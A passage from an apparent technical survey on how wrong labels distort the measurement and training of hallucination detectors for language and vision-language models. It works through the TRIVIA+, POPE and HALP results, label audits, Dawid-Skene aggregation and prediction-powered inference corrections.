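- **Model-made labels:** a language model judged every answer. These labels were only 74.9% accurate.

One method tested was Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge, with three worked examples in its prompt. Its accuracy against the human labels was 0.738. For labels flipped at random, the formula predicts a score of 0.667, and the measured score was 0.656. Against the model-made labels, which contained far more errors, the same judge scored 0.930, above the ceiling of 0.749 for those labels.

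A more general version of the accuracy formula accounts for all of these results. Let h be the hallucination detector's true accuracy on just those items that have a wrong label. The test counts its correct answers there as mistakes and its mistakes as correct answers, so

Measured accuracy = A + e(1 − 2h)

If h equals A, this is the formula for random errors. If h is below one half, the wrong labels raise the score. Solving for h gives the last column below.

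| Test labels | Wrong labels | Measured accuracy | True accuracy on wrongly labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.738 | – |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.656 | 77% |
| Dissenting labels | 15% | 0.684 | 68% |
| Dissenting annotators | 15% | 0.716 | 57% |
| Model-made | 25% | 0.930 | 12% |

Randomly flipped labels are mostly on easy answers, which the judge gets right, so the flips cause its correct verdicts to be scored as errors. Annotators tend to mislabel hard answers, where the judge is often wrong too, so their mistakes lower its score less. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a conjecture.

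The model-made labels were wrong on almost exactly the same answers as the judge. We can infer from the three accuracies that both were wrong on about 22% of the answers, compared with under 7% if their errors had been independent. The test marked the judge correct on that 22%.

This is not surprising, because the labelling model worked from the same instructions as the study's basic judge. The tested judge adds only the three examples to those instructions. The basic judge is itself 74.9% accurate, and the paper gives no score for it against the model-made labels, so those labels are probably the basic judge's own outputs. The experiment is therefore an extreme case, and a hallucination detector that has less in common with its labeller should gain less.

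The human labels also contain errors, because the annotators were 77% accurate. Several votes per answer will have removed many of these errors, but the "true" accuracy of 0.738 still depends on the votes being correct.

### A vision-language model above the ceiling

POPE shows the same effect with images. Neuhaus and Hein removed the ambiguous questions from its random version, leaving 2,774. A model that answered all of these correctly would have a balanced accuracy of 94.5% by POPE's original labels. InternVL2.5-26B's score by those labels, calculated from the published counts, is between 94.4% and 95.8%. The exact value depends on its answers to 19 ambiguous questions, which the counts do not show separately. The model got 120 of the 2,774 questions wrong by the corrected labels, but by the original labels it did about as well as a model with no errors, and probably better.

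If InternVL2.5-26B's errors had been independent of the label errors, it would have scored about 91%. But it reported between 51 and 75 of the 139 objects that POPE wrongly lists as present, or at least 37%, compared with at most 4% of the other absent objects. The model made many of the same mistakes as COCO's annotators, and POPE counted those answers as correct.

A score above the calculated ceiling therefore means that either the estimate of the label errors is wrong or the method makes the same errors as the labels. Shared errors can also raise a weaker hallucination detector's score without pushing it above the ceiling, so a score below the ceiling doesn't rule them out.

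### Changes in the ranking of methods

Independent label errors shrink all the gaps between methods by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking on a large enough test set, but they make it harder to establish. For example, if 15% of the labels are flipped at random, two methods with true accuracies of 90% and 88% score 78% and 76.6%. The gap is smaller and the scores vary more from sample to sample, so telling the two methods apart takes almost four times as many items when each is tested on a separate sample.

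Systematic errors can reverse the order. These are the accuracies on TRIVIA+ of all five methods in the noise experiment:

| Method | Human labels | Random flips | Model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.578 | 0.747 |
| Basic judge | 0.749 | 0.664 | – |
| Judge with examples | 0.738 | 0.656 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.685 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.913 |

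SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other sampled answers, is the most accurate method when scored against the human labels. When the methods are scored against the model-made labels, SelfCheckGPT trails two of the judges by more than 16 points, and the judge with the optimised prompt rises from last place to second.

The random flips also changed the order of the methods, which the formula does not predict. The formula works well for the three judges, whose scores are all within about 0.01 of the predicted values and stay in the same order. It predicts 0.680 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.659 for the fine-tuned model, both much too high. These two methods produce graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for each that gave the best F1 on the test set. With noisy labels, this procedure probably led to a different, less accurate threshold. Menon and colleagues prove that independent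 label errors do not change the best threshold for balanced accuracy, but in general they do change it for other measures, including F1. When the threshold changes, the noisy and clean tests measure different hallucination detectors.

The earlier comparison of POPE rankings mixed two changes, since RePOPE both corrects labels and removes ambiguous questions. For one pair of models, the published counts are enough to isolate the effect of the label corrections. On the same 2,774 unambiguous questions, the original labels put InternVL2.5-26B ahead of Ovis2-8B, with a balanced accuracy of at least 94.4% against at most 94.4% (the bounds round to the same figure, but the ranges do not overlap). The corrected labels put Ovis2-8B ahead, 96.4% to 96.2%. The gap is small, but the reversal is due to the labels alone because the questions are the same.

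The shared source of error can be something unrelated to images or hallucination, such as the length of the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), a text-only study that uses length as its main example, argues that any bias present in both the labels and a method's scores will distort AUROC. The distortion is a consistent shift, so a larger test set does not average it out, and it can favour some methods over others.

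A small calculation shows how this works. Of 1,000 answers, half are long, and one in five is hallucinated regardless of length. The labeller finds every hallucination but also marks 30% of the supported long answers, much as a strict judge penalises extra detail. Now compare two methods:

- One scores answers purely by length, which says nothing about whether they are hallucinated. Its true AUROC is 0.50. But 220 of the 320 answers labelled hallucinated are long, compared with 280 of the 680 labelled supported, so its measured AUROC is 0.638.
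- The other takes no account of length and has a true AUROC of 0.70. For this method the label errors are independent, with a = 0.375 and b = 0, so its measured AUROC is 0.625.

The useless method scores highest. The paper considers length the most severe case and expects others to be harder to spot, such as vocabulary or writing style when a language model both labels the answers and supplies the confidence scores.

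### Working back to the true score

When the errors are independent and their rates are known, the AUROC formula can be turned around:

True AUROC = (measured AUROC − (a + b)/2) ÷ (1 − a − b)

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes a similar correction to the error rates of a classifier for nuclear particles. The classifier looks much more accurate on the corrected curve than it did when scored against the noisy test labels.

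Correcting a measured AUROC for label errors magnifies any uncertainty about how often the labeller is wrong. In the earlier table, with 10% of the items hallucinated, a measured AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a true one of 0.85 if the labeller wrongly marks 5% of supported items as hallucinated. If it wrongly marks 8%, the same measurement corresponds to about 0.92. Researchers often estimate this error rate from a hundred or so items, and here a three-point difference in it moves a hallucination detector's corrected score from fair to good.

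If the errors are not independent, the correction can make the score less accurate. The equivalent formula gives a true accuracy of 136% when applied to the accuracy of 0.930 on TRIVIA+'s model-made labels. For InternVL2.5-26B on POPE, it gives between 99.96% and 101.5%, although the model scores 96.2% on the corrected labels. Values above 100% are clearly wrong, but a reader could accept 99.96% as correct.

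### Other reasons for a low score

A hallucination detector may score below 1 even when every label is correct, and researchers sometimes call that limit a ceiling too. Xue and colleagues study methods that ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. They estimate the best score any such method could reach by training a neural network to predict the labels from the pattern of agreement. Existing methods already come close to that limit, and adding answers from a second model raises it. This ceiling depends on how much the agreement between answers can reveal, but it is measured against GPT-4's labels, so any errors in those labels also affect it.

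*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates a similar limit for classification in general, the highest AUROC that any method could reach using the information in each item. It averages several labels per item and treats the average as a noisy estimate of the probability that the item is positive. The bound on the error in the estimated limit is proportional to 1 ÷ (θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the share of positive items. This factor is 4 when half the items are positive and 51 when 2% are. Rare hallucinations therefore make this limit hard to estimate, and they also lower the limit imposed by label errors.

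Testing on tasks whose labels cannot be disputed is one way to find out how much of a low score is due to the labels. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) do this in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, using text-only tasks such as matrix multiplication, for which a program computes the single correct output in advance. They chose such tasks because they consider measures like AUROC highly sensitive to label errors. Across more than 50 language models, confidence scores still often failed to separate correct elements of an answer from incorrect ones, though they did better on whole lines. Wrong labels can make a good hallucination detector look weak, but some detectors perform poorly even when the labels are correct.

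## Training hallucination detectors and probes on imperfect labels

Wrong labels in the training data change what a hallucination detector learns, and so the decisions it makes wherever people use it, while wrong labels in a test set change only its measured score. Both kinds of error affect most probes, because researchers usually label one set of answers, train on part of it and test on the rest.

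### How to build a probe

HALP is a typical example. Its probes predict whether a vision-language model will hallucinate before the model has written the first word of its answer. Kogilathota and colleagues built them in five steps:

1. **Collect questions.** They took 10,000 questions about images from six existing benchmarks, including 1,230 from POPE.
2. **Record activations.** They ran eight models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, once on each image and question, and saved the activations at eleven points. One point is the average output of the vision encoder, the component that processes the image before the language model receives it. Five more are at the last image token, at five depths from the first layer of the language model to the last. The other five are at the last token of the question, at the same depths.
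3. **Label the answers.** Each model answered the questions, and GPT-4 labelled the answers without seeing the images.
4. **Fit a classifier.** For each point, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the questions. It turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1.
5. **Test it.** They tested the network on the other 20%, again using GPT-4's labels.

Detection usually worked best at the last token of the question. The table gives the AUROC for four of the eight models and the average across all eight. The second and third columns are from the final layer.

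| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-VL | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Average of all eight | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

In Gemma 3, the AUROC at the last question token rises from 0.72 in the first layer to 0.92 halfway through. In Molmo, another of the eight models, it peaks at 0.94, also halfway through.

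GPT-4 labelled only about one answer in ten as hallucinated, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold with the best F1, the probes for every model except FastVLM caught 57% to 80% of the answers labelled as hallucinated, and only 49% to 57% of the answers they flagged had that label. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real hallucinations that GPT-4 missed.

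The probes may also get part of their score by detecting the kind of question. Averaged over the models, hallucination rates ranged from 6% to 47% across eight subject areas. Based on the published rates, a method that used only a question's subject area would get an AUROC of about 0.64. Within each area, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.86, below the overall average of 0.87. They did worst on questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated most.

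### Where other probes get their labels

After the model has answered, FaithSCAN uses a small network to weigh and combine the probability of each token in the answer, the model's uncertainty at that token, the activations, and features of the image into one score. Tong and colleagues trained it on 2,000 answers per dataset, with labels from their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On three datasets, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.75 for InstructBLIP's answers and 0.69 to 0.83 for LLaVA's. A plain logistic regression trained on the same labels did slightly better in two of these six tests.

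HALP's and FaithSCAN's scores are not comparable, partly because their probes learn different definitions of hallucination. HALP's judge should accept an addition such as "It is early morning" unless it contradicts the reference answer or invents an object, while FaithSCAN's judge counts unverifiable content as hallucinated. A probe that learned one rule perfectly would still make errors when scored by the other.

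HALP's labels also depend on the benchmarks that supplied the reference answers. If POPE's answer key lists a motorcycle that isn't in the image and a model correctly answers "no", GPT-4 will probably label the answer as hallucinated. The probe then learns to predict a hallucination from activations that led to a correct answer.

### Random errors in training labels

Let p be the true probability that an answer with given activations is hallucinated. As before, m is the share of hallucinated answers that the labeller misses, and f is the share of supported answers that it wrongly marks. If these rates are the same for all answers of each kind, the probability that the answer has a hallucination label is

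p′ = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

With enough data, a flexible probe learns p′ instead of p. As long as m + f is below 1, p′ increases linearly with p, so the probe still ranks answers in the same order as p would, and its true AUROC does not fall.

If the two error rates are equal, the best yes/no rule also stays the same. With 15% of the labels flipped, a true probability of 60% becomes 57%, and a true probability of 40% becomes 43%, so a rule that flags anything above 50% still makes the same decisions.

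Unequal error rates move the threshold. Suppose a labeller misses 30% of hallucinations but wrongly marks only 2% of supported answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being hallucinated then gets

p′ = 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 43%

and a probe with a threshold of 50% lets it through. In effect, it flags an answer only if the true probability is above 71%. Lowering the threshold to 36% would restore the original rule, but finding that number requires knowing the labeller's error rates or having some correct labels.

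Having enough data is an important condition. In the example with 15% of the labels flipped, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 20 points to 14, and it takes about twice as many answers to tell them apart with the same confidence. A flexible classifier trained on a small dataset can also memorise individual wrong labels. HALP's probes on the question token have more than a million adjustable weights but were trained on 8,000 questions, only about 800 of which have a hallucination label.

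### Systematic errors in training labels

More data does not help if the labeller's error rates depend on the content. A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 object mentions. For 100 of them, the image shows a lookalike of the named object, and 80 of these mentions are hallucinated. Of the other 900, 90 are hallucinated. The labeller misses 70 of the 170 hallucinations. The next table shows the share of mentions labelled as hallucinated if those 70 errors are spread evenly over all hallucinations, and if they all involve lookalikes.

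| Mentions | Truly hallucinated | Labelled, errors spread evenly | Labelled, errors all on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike in the image | 80% | 47% | 10% |
| All others | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The labels are 93% accurate in both cases. If the errors are spread evenly, a probe can still learn that lookalikes are much more suspect than other objects, but if the errors are concentrated on lookalikes, it learns that they are no more suspect than anything else. More labels from the same source would only make this wrong estimate more precise, and fitting them more closely would make the probe better at reproducing the labeller's errors. Lowering the threshold would not help either, because the probe would flag both groups equally.

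Tong and colleagues propose giving doubtful labels less weight. They estimate the reliability of each label from repeated judging, from further sampled answers, and from asking for an explicit self-check. Training can then use these estimates as weights. In a simple version, the probe minimises

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

where lossᵢ is the penalty for a poor prediction on answer i and wᵢ is the reliability of its label. A label with a weight of 0.2 counts a fifth as much as one with a weight of 1. The labels themselves stay the same, and the finished hallucination detector runs no slower.

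This kind of weighting helps if wrong labels are less stable than correct ones. That is plausible for borderline answers, where a judge may change its verdict between rounds. But a mistake that the judge repeats every round looks reliable and gets a high weight. The weights could even make systematic errors worse by reducing the influence of difficult answers that the judge happened to label correctly.

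### Experiments with wrong training labels

The most direct evidence comes from TRIVIA+, which is text-only. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to detect hallucinations, using either the human labels or one of the four noisy versions described earlier, and tested each resulting model against the human labels. They also tested the model trained on human labels against each noisy set. The table shows the F1 scores.

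| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels only in training | Wrong labels only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random flips (15%) | 0.631 | 0.620 |
| Dissenting labels (15%) | 0.632 | 0.612 |
| Dissenting annotators (15%) | 0.638 | 0.664 |
| Model-made labels (25%) | 0.643 | 0.708 |

All four kinds of training noise lowered F1, by 0.020 to 0.032. Noise in the test labels had a larger and less predictable effect. With the model-made test labels, F1 rose while the same model's accuracy fell. F1 rose partly because a higher share of answers was labelled hallucinated, which tends to raise it.

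The paper's training experiment found no clear difference between random and content-dependent errors, although its introduction singles out content-dependent noise as a serious problem. Random flips gave the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, 73.2%, slightly above the result with human labels. These differences are too small to rank the kinds of noise.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether imitating a labeller is harmful. A perfect copy of the model that made the labels would have been 74.9% accurate, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's accuracy even with human labels, so closer imitation would have helped. Imitation is riskier when a probe could become more accurate than its labeller, or when the labeller's mistakes fall on the answers that matter most.

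Two other methods in the study use labelled answers only as examples or to improve a judge's prompt. Their F1 scores changed by less than 0.02, because a few wrong examples have little influence on a model that already follows written instructions.

A second text-only study found almost no effect from wrong labels. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, score an answer by its token entropies. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. The method uses labels only to select supported answers, whose token entropies form a reference distribution F₀. The score is

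√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

F₀(x) is the share of reference entropies at or below x. If an answer's mean entropy is at the 60th percentile of the reference and its maximum is at the 90th, the score is √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73.

Villani and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the labels used to build the reference, across 80 combinations of models and datasets. The median AUROC stayed at 0.653. They conclude that the method can safely use labels from an imperfect judge.

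But a version that used no labels also had a median AUROC of 0.653. Replacing the reference stretches or compresses the scale, but an answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another still scores at least as high. The labels contribute almost nothing to the ranking, so corrupting them does little damage. This robustness does not extend to probes, which learn from their labels which activations matter. The study also tested only random flips, and it measured AUROC against labels from another judge, GPT-4.1-nano, whose errors can still distort the 0.653.

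### When correct labels teach the wrong thing

Even if every label is correct, a probe can learn to detect something other than hallucination. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods on six text-only datasets. Four supply ready-made correct and hallucinated answers in the prompt instead of having the model write its own. If the two kinds of answer differ in style, a probe can tell them apart by their wording.

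To measure how much surface text contributes to detection scores, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the words of the answers, without access to any model's activations. On HaluEval, for which ChatGPT generated the answer pairs, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.98. Their probe, DRIFT, which uses differences between the activations in four upper layers, scored 0.96. When they had the model write its answers freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. They conclude that surface text explains most of the very high scores on such datasets.

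The fine-tuned Mistral-7B in Chen and colleagues' study shows a similar pattern. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, but 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, both of which contain naturally occurring hallucinations.

The other two datasets in *PARALLAX*, HaluBench and RAGTruth, have freely written answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA, an older probe that uses a single layer, both reached 0.91 on HaluBench but were at chance on RAGTruth, with 0.47 and 0.46. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, an automated judge labelled HaluBench and human experts labelled RAGTruth. The probes may have learned patterns specific to the judge's labels, but there are other explanations. The word-based baseline reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may account for part of the probes' success there. On RAGTruth, the probes may have had too little training data, with only about 400 examples, while DRIFT's input for the main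 model, Llama-3.3-70B, contains 49,164 numbers. The expert labels were learnable, since Mistral-7B did fairly well on RAGTruth's questions after fine-tuning.

### Human labels on SHEEP

Mickus and colleagues adapted HalluShift++, which uses a model's activations, attention patterns and confidence to detect hallucinations, and tested it on SHEEP's human-labeled answers about images. They ran every image, question and answer through LLaVA-NeXT, even when another model had written the answer, and trained a classifier to assign each token to one of SHEEP's five error types or to "no hallucination". F1 was only 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers had chosen the answers.

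This task is much harder than HALP's because the classifier has to find the exact words and name the type of error, and the annotators often disagreed about both. Most tokens are supported, so even a modest false-alarm rate lowers precision, which was about 0.23. The low F1 therefore does not show that internal signals are useless or that HALP's probes would fail on human labels.

Adjusting the threshold for "no hallucination" helped in most cases. Mickus and colleagues chose a new threshold using answers from one source and applied it to answers from each of the others. F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.08 when the threshold came from human-written answers or from any model except LLaVA-NeXT, but fell by about 0.01 when it came from LLaVA-NeXT's answers. Mickus and colleagues see this as a bias from using the same model to write the answers and supply the activations. LLaVA-NeXT was the only model that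 did both, so the cause could also be something particular to it.

### Testing a probe on correct labels

Two hypothetical probes are trained on labels from the same judge. The test set has 1,000 new answers, and the judge mislabels 100 of them. Each probe agrees with the judge on 810 of its 900 correct labels. Probe A has also learned most of the judge's mistakes, while probe B has learned few.

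| | Agrees with the judge's wrong labels | Accuracy on the judge's labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% |
| Probe B | 20 of 100 | 83% | 89% |

A is seven points better than B when scored against the judge's labels, but seven points worse when scored against the correct labels. Correct labels also show which hallucinations a probe misses, such as those involving lookalikes, and whether its threshold is too high or too low.

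The published results for HALP's probes do not include such a test. Kogilathota and colleagues used their expert labels to check GPT-4, not the probes. Testing the probes on those labels would not have shown whether their predictions tend to match GPT-4's labels or the experts', because GPT-4 and the experts disagreed on only six answers.

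## Checking, correcting and replacing labels

Producing correct labels takes time and money, so it makes sense to check the quality of existing ones first. Yan and colleagues did this for six hallucination benchmarks with a framework called HQM (Hallucination benchmark Quality Measurement), which uses four checks from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing.

- **Repeatability:** run the benchmark twice with different random seeds and correlate the models' scores.
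- **Rewording:** rephrase the prompts and correlate the new scores with the old ones.
- **Valid content:** inspect a sample of items by hand and count the share with a correct, unambiguous reference.
- **Match with people:** have people evaluate the models' answers and correlate their results with the benchmark's.

The table gives the correlations for 20 versions of nine open-source models. The last row is a benchmark that Yan and colleagues built themselves.

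| Benchmark | Task | Repeated | Reworded | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER-d | Yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER-g | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Open questions, graded by a judge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open questions, graded by a judge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
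| HQH | Open questions, errors counted by a judge | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

POPE's low figure for rewording has little to do with its labels. Yan and colleagues negated its questions, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B then answered "no" to almost all of them, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 50%. Much smaller changes in wording affected captions. When "Describe the image" became "Provide a description of the image", one version of InstructBLIP wrote 10 words instead of 105, and its CHAIR rate on AMBER-g fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

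The check of valid content, which does concern the labels, found 84% of POPE's items valid, close to the roughly 85% that Neuhaus and Hein confirmed when they relabelled the whole benchmark. It found 90% of items valid in AMBER-d, which also relies on COCO's annotations.

POPE correlated at 0.96 with human evaluation although about one item in six was faulty. The models differed so much in quality that even a noisy answer key could put them roughly in order, which is much harder when models score within a point of each other. Correlation also doesn't reveal consistent errors, so a judge that reported twice the hallucination rate people found for every model would still correlate perfectly with human evaluation.

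In MMHal and GAVIE, the judge grades how badly an answer hallucinates, but Yan and colleagues think language models cannot do this consistently. For their own High-Quality Hallucination benchmark (HQH), they kept GPT-4o as the judge but had it decide whether the main answer matches the reference and then count false extra claims. A language model drafted the questions from existing image annotations, and people reviewed them all and removed those with unclear wording or a wrong reference answer, leaving 4,000 questions. HQH's closer agreement with human judgments could come from the new scoring, the cleaning or both, and Yan and colleagues also designed the test on which it did well.

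Counting the extra claims changes the results. GLM-4V-9B got the main answer wrong slightly less often than GPT-4o (32.1% against 33.0%), but 42.2% of its responses contained a hallucination somewhere, compared with 37.0% of GPT-4o's.

### What an audit of 200 labels can establish

An audit compares a random sample of labels with careful human ones. If the two agree on a share p of n items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

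1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

| Items checked | Margin at 95% agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 points |
| 200 | ±3.0 points |
| 800 | ±1.5 points |
| 3,200 | ±0.8 points |

With 200 items and 95% agreement, the true agreement rate is probably between 92% and 98%. That is enough to show that a labeller is broadly usable, but not to choose between two labellers that are 95% and 96% accurate. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many items.

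The margin of error grows quickly when an audit has several parts. Wang and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's labels, but only 43 of the objects that PVFH-Bench lists as present. Two of those 43 were wrong, so the error rate among all the objects listed as present could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

Rare hallucinations cause the same difficulty. Suppose a random sample of 200 answers contains 20 hallucinated ones, which may have been true of the sample Kogilathota and colleagues used to check GPT-4. If the labeller misses 3 of the 20, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%, even though the estimate of its overall accuracy looks precise.

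A better design is to sample flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and people check 100 from each group and find that 20 of the flagged answers are supported and 3 of the unflagged ones are hallucinated. Scaling up these results gives 800 hallucinations caught and about 270 missed, so the true rate is about 10.7% and the judge catches about three quarters of them. The estimate of 270 is rough, because 3 in 100 is compatible with about 90 to 760 missed hallucinations. Further checking should therefore go to the unflagged answers.

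An audit that reports only the error in the measured rate can miss wrong labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a text-only study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the rate was off by only 4 points although 24 labels were wrong. The study's annotators also saw the judge's verdict on the form where they entered their own label, which may have pulled them towards agreeing with it.

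### Repairing individual labels

When an audit finds too many errors, the simplest repair is to collect more labels only for the items on which annotators disagree. Chen and colleagues did this for part of TRIVIA+. Two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if the four labels gave no three-to-one majority, another two people did.

This saves a lot of work. Suppose each annotator gets 10% of sentences wrong, independently of the others:

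| | Votes per sentence | Wrong labels | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes on every sentence | 3.0 | 2.8% | – |
| Two votes, then up to four more | 2.4 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

If the first two annotators make the same mistake, the sentence never reaches a third. In TRIVIA+, pairs of annotators who agreed were still wrong 11% of the time.

Not all votes deserve the same weight, either. The Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is without any correct labels to compare with:

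1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional label.
2. For each annotator, calculate how often they mark provisionally hallucinated items and how often they mark provisionally supported ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is hallucinated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the model has estimated that 30% of sentences are hallucinated. It has also found that annotator A marks 95% of hallucinated sentences and 5% of supported ones, while B and C each mark 60% and 30%. A now marks a sentence that B and C leave unmarked. The two explanations have these weights:

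Hallucinated: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.046

Supported: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.017

The probability of a hallucination is 0.046 ÷ (0.046 + 0.017), or 73%, although the vote was two to one against it.

The model assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If B and C are judges built on the same language model, they will repeat each other's mistakes, and their agreement will raise the estimated accuracy of both. The model also assumes that each item has one true label. An annotator who follows the guidelines strictly and marks "It is early morning" as unsupported will look unreliable if the others are more lenient. Chen and colleagues used the model cautiously, removing several weak annotators on the basis of its estimates and then taking majority votes among three people for the remaining two thirds of the data.

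### Sending disagreements between models to people

*HalluWord*, released in November 2026, uses human reviewers only for responses on which its two labelling models, GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus, disagree. Each model receives the image, the question, the response and a reference answer, and marks the hallucinated words. In 8.2% of responses, the models' marks partly overlapped. Words that both models marked keep their labels, and people check those that only one marked. People also review the 8.4% of responses on which the models disagreed in some other way.

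In all, people looked at 16.7% of the responses, or about 15,300 of 92,000. The low rate of disagreement does not show how many mistakes the two models share. In a simplified case where each response's label is either right or wrong, two models that each mislabel 10% of responses and disagree on 16.7% are both wrong on (20 − 16.7) ÷ 2 = 1.7%. If each mislabels 15%, the same disagreement rate means that both are wrong on 6.7%.

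The additional audit of 300 responses does not settle this, because it covered responses in which both models had marked some of the same words, so it could not find hallucinations that both had missed entirely. A random sample of all the agreed labels, including those for responses that both models had judged free of hallucinations, would be more informative.

*HalluWord* also tests GPT-6.1-sol as a hallucination detector, using labels that the model helped to make. GPT-6.1-sol's average F1 on responses from five models was 70.5%, compared with 69.4% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which was not used in the labelling. That 1.1-point gap could easily be due to GPT-6.1-sol making the same mistakes in detection as in labelling, since the labels would count those mistakes as correct.

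A trained model can also help find the wrong labels in its own training data. A model that has trained for long enough fits the wrong labels too, so its loss on them is no longer high. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at which of the model's weights an example would change if training continued. The method gives the example the label of the most similar other class and flags it if the pattern of weight changes then fits better.

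In their tests on image classification, nearly all the flagged labels were wrong, but the method missed many errors between similar categories. On one set of photographs with human labels, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated categories and 28% of those between related ones. It therefore tends to miss errors like a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, the kind that matters most for hallucination labels.

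### Correcting a rate without correcting the labels

Someone who only needs a hallucination rate can correct the rate without fixing individual labels. The correction requires two figures from an audit: sensitivity, the share of hallucinated items that the labeller marks, and specificity, the share of supported items that it leaves unmarked.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and marks 30% of answers. If the true rate is π, its marks are 85% of the hallucinated answers plus 10% of the supported ones:

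0.30 = 0.85π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.75π

Solving for π gives 0.20 ÷ 0.75 = 26.7%. In general, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it,

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. With these error rates, the judge overestimates any true rate below 40% and underestimates any above it.

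The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. In their text-only paper *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the judged answers and the human-labelled sample. In the example, with 10,000 judged answers and 200 random ones that people have also labelled, the margin is about ±6 points.

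But 200 human labels alone would give almost the same margin. The formula uses these labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the 200 answers people marked as hallucinated. Lee and colleagues derive when adding a judge helps. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when 50% of answers are hallucinated, 93% when 10% are, and 98% when 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of human preferences met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

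Prediction-powered inference makes fuller use of the human labels. It starts with the judge's rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the sample:

Estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

If the judge marks 30% of all answers and 31% of the sample as hallucinated, and people mark 27.5% of the sample, the estimated hallucination rate is 30 + (27.5 − 31) = 26.5%. The formula adjusts for the slightly higher share of suspect answers that the sample happened to contain.

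A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less accurate:

Estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the previous formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ in the example is about 0.7. The next table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | 95% margin |
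|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | ±0.9 points, around the wrong value |
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

PPI++ is about as precise here as 400 human labels would be on their own.

### When the corrections fail

The sensitivity-specificity formula is unreliable when an audit contains very few items of one kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were below zero.

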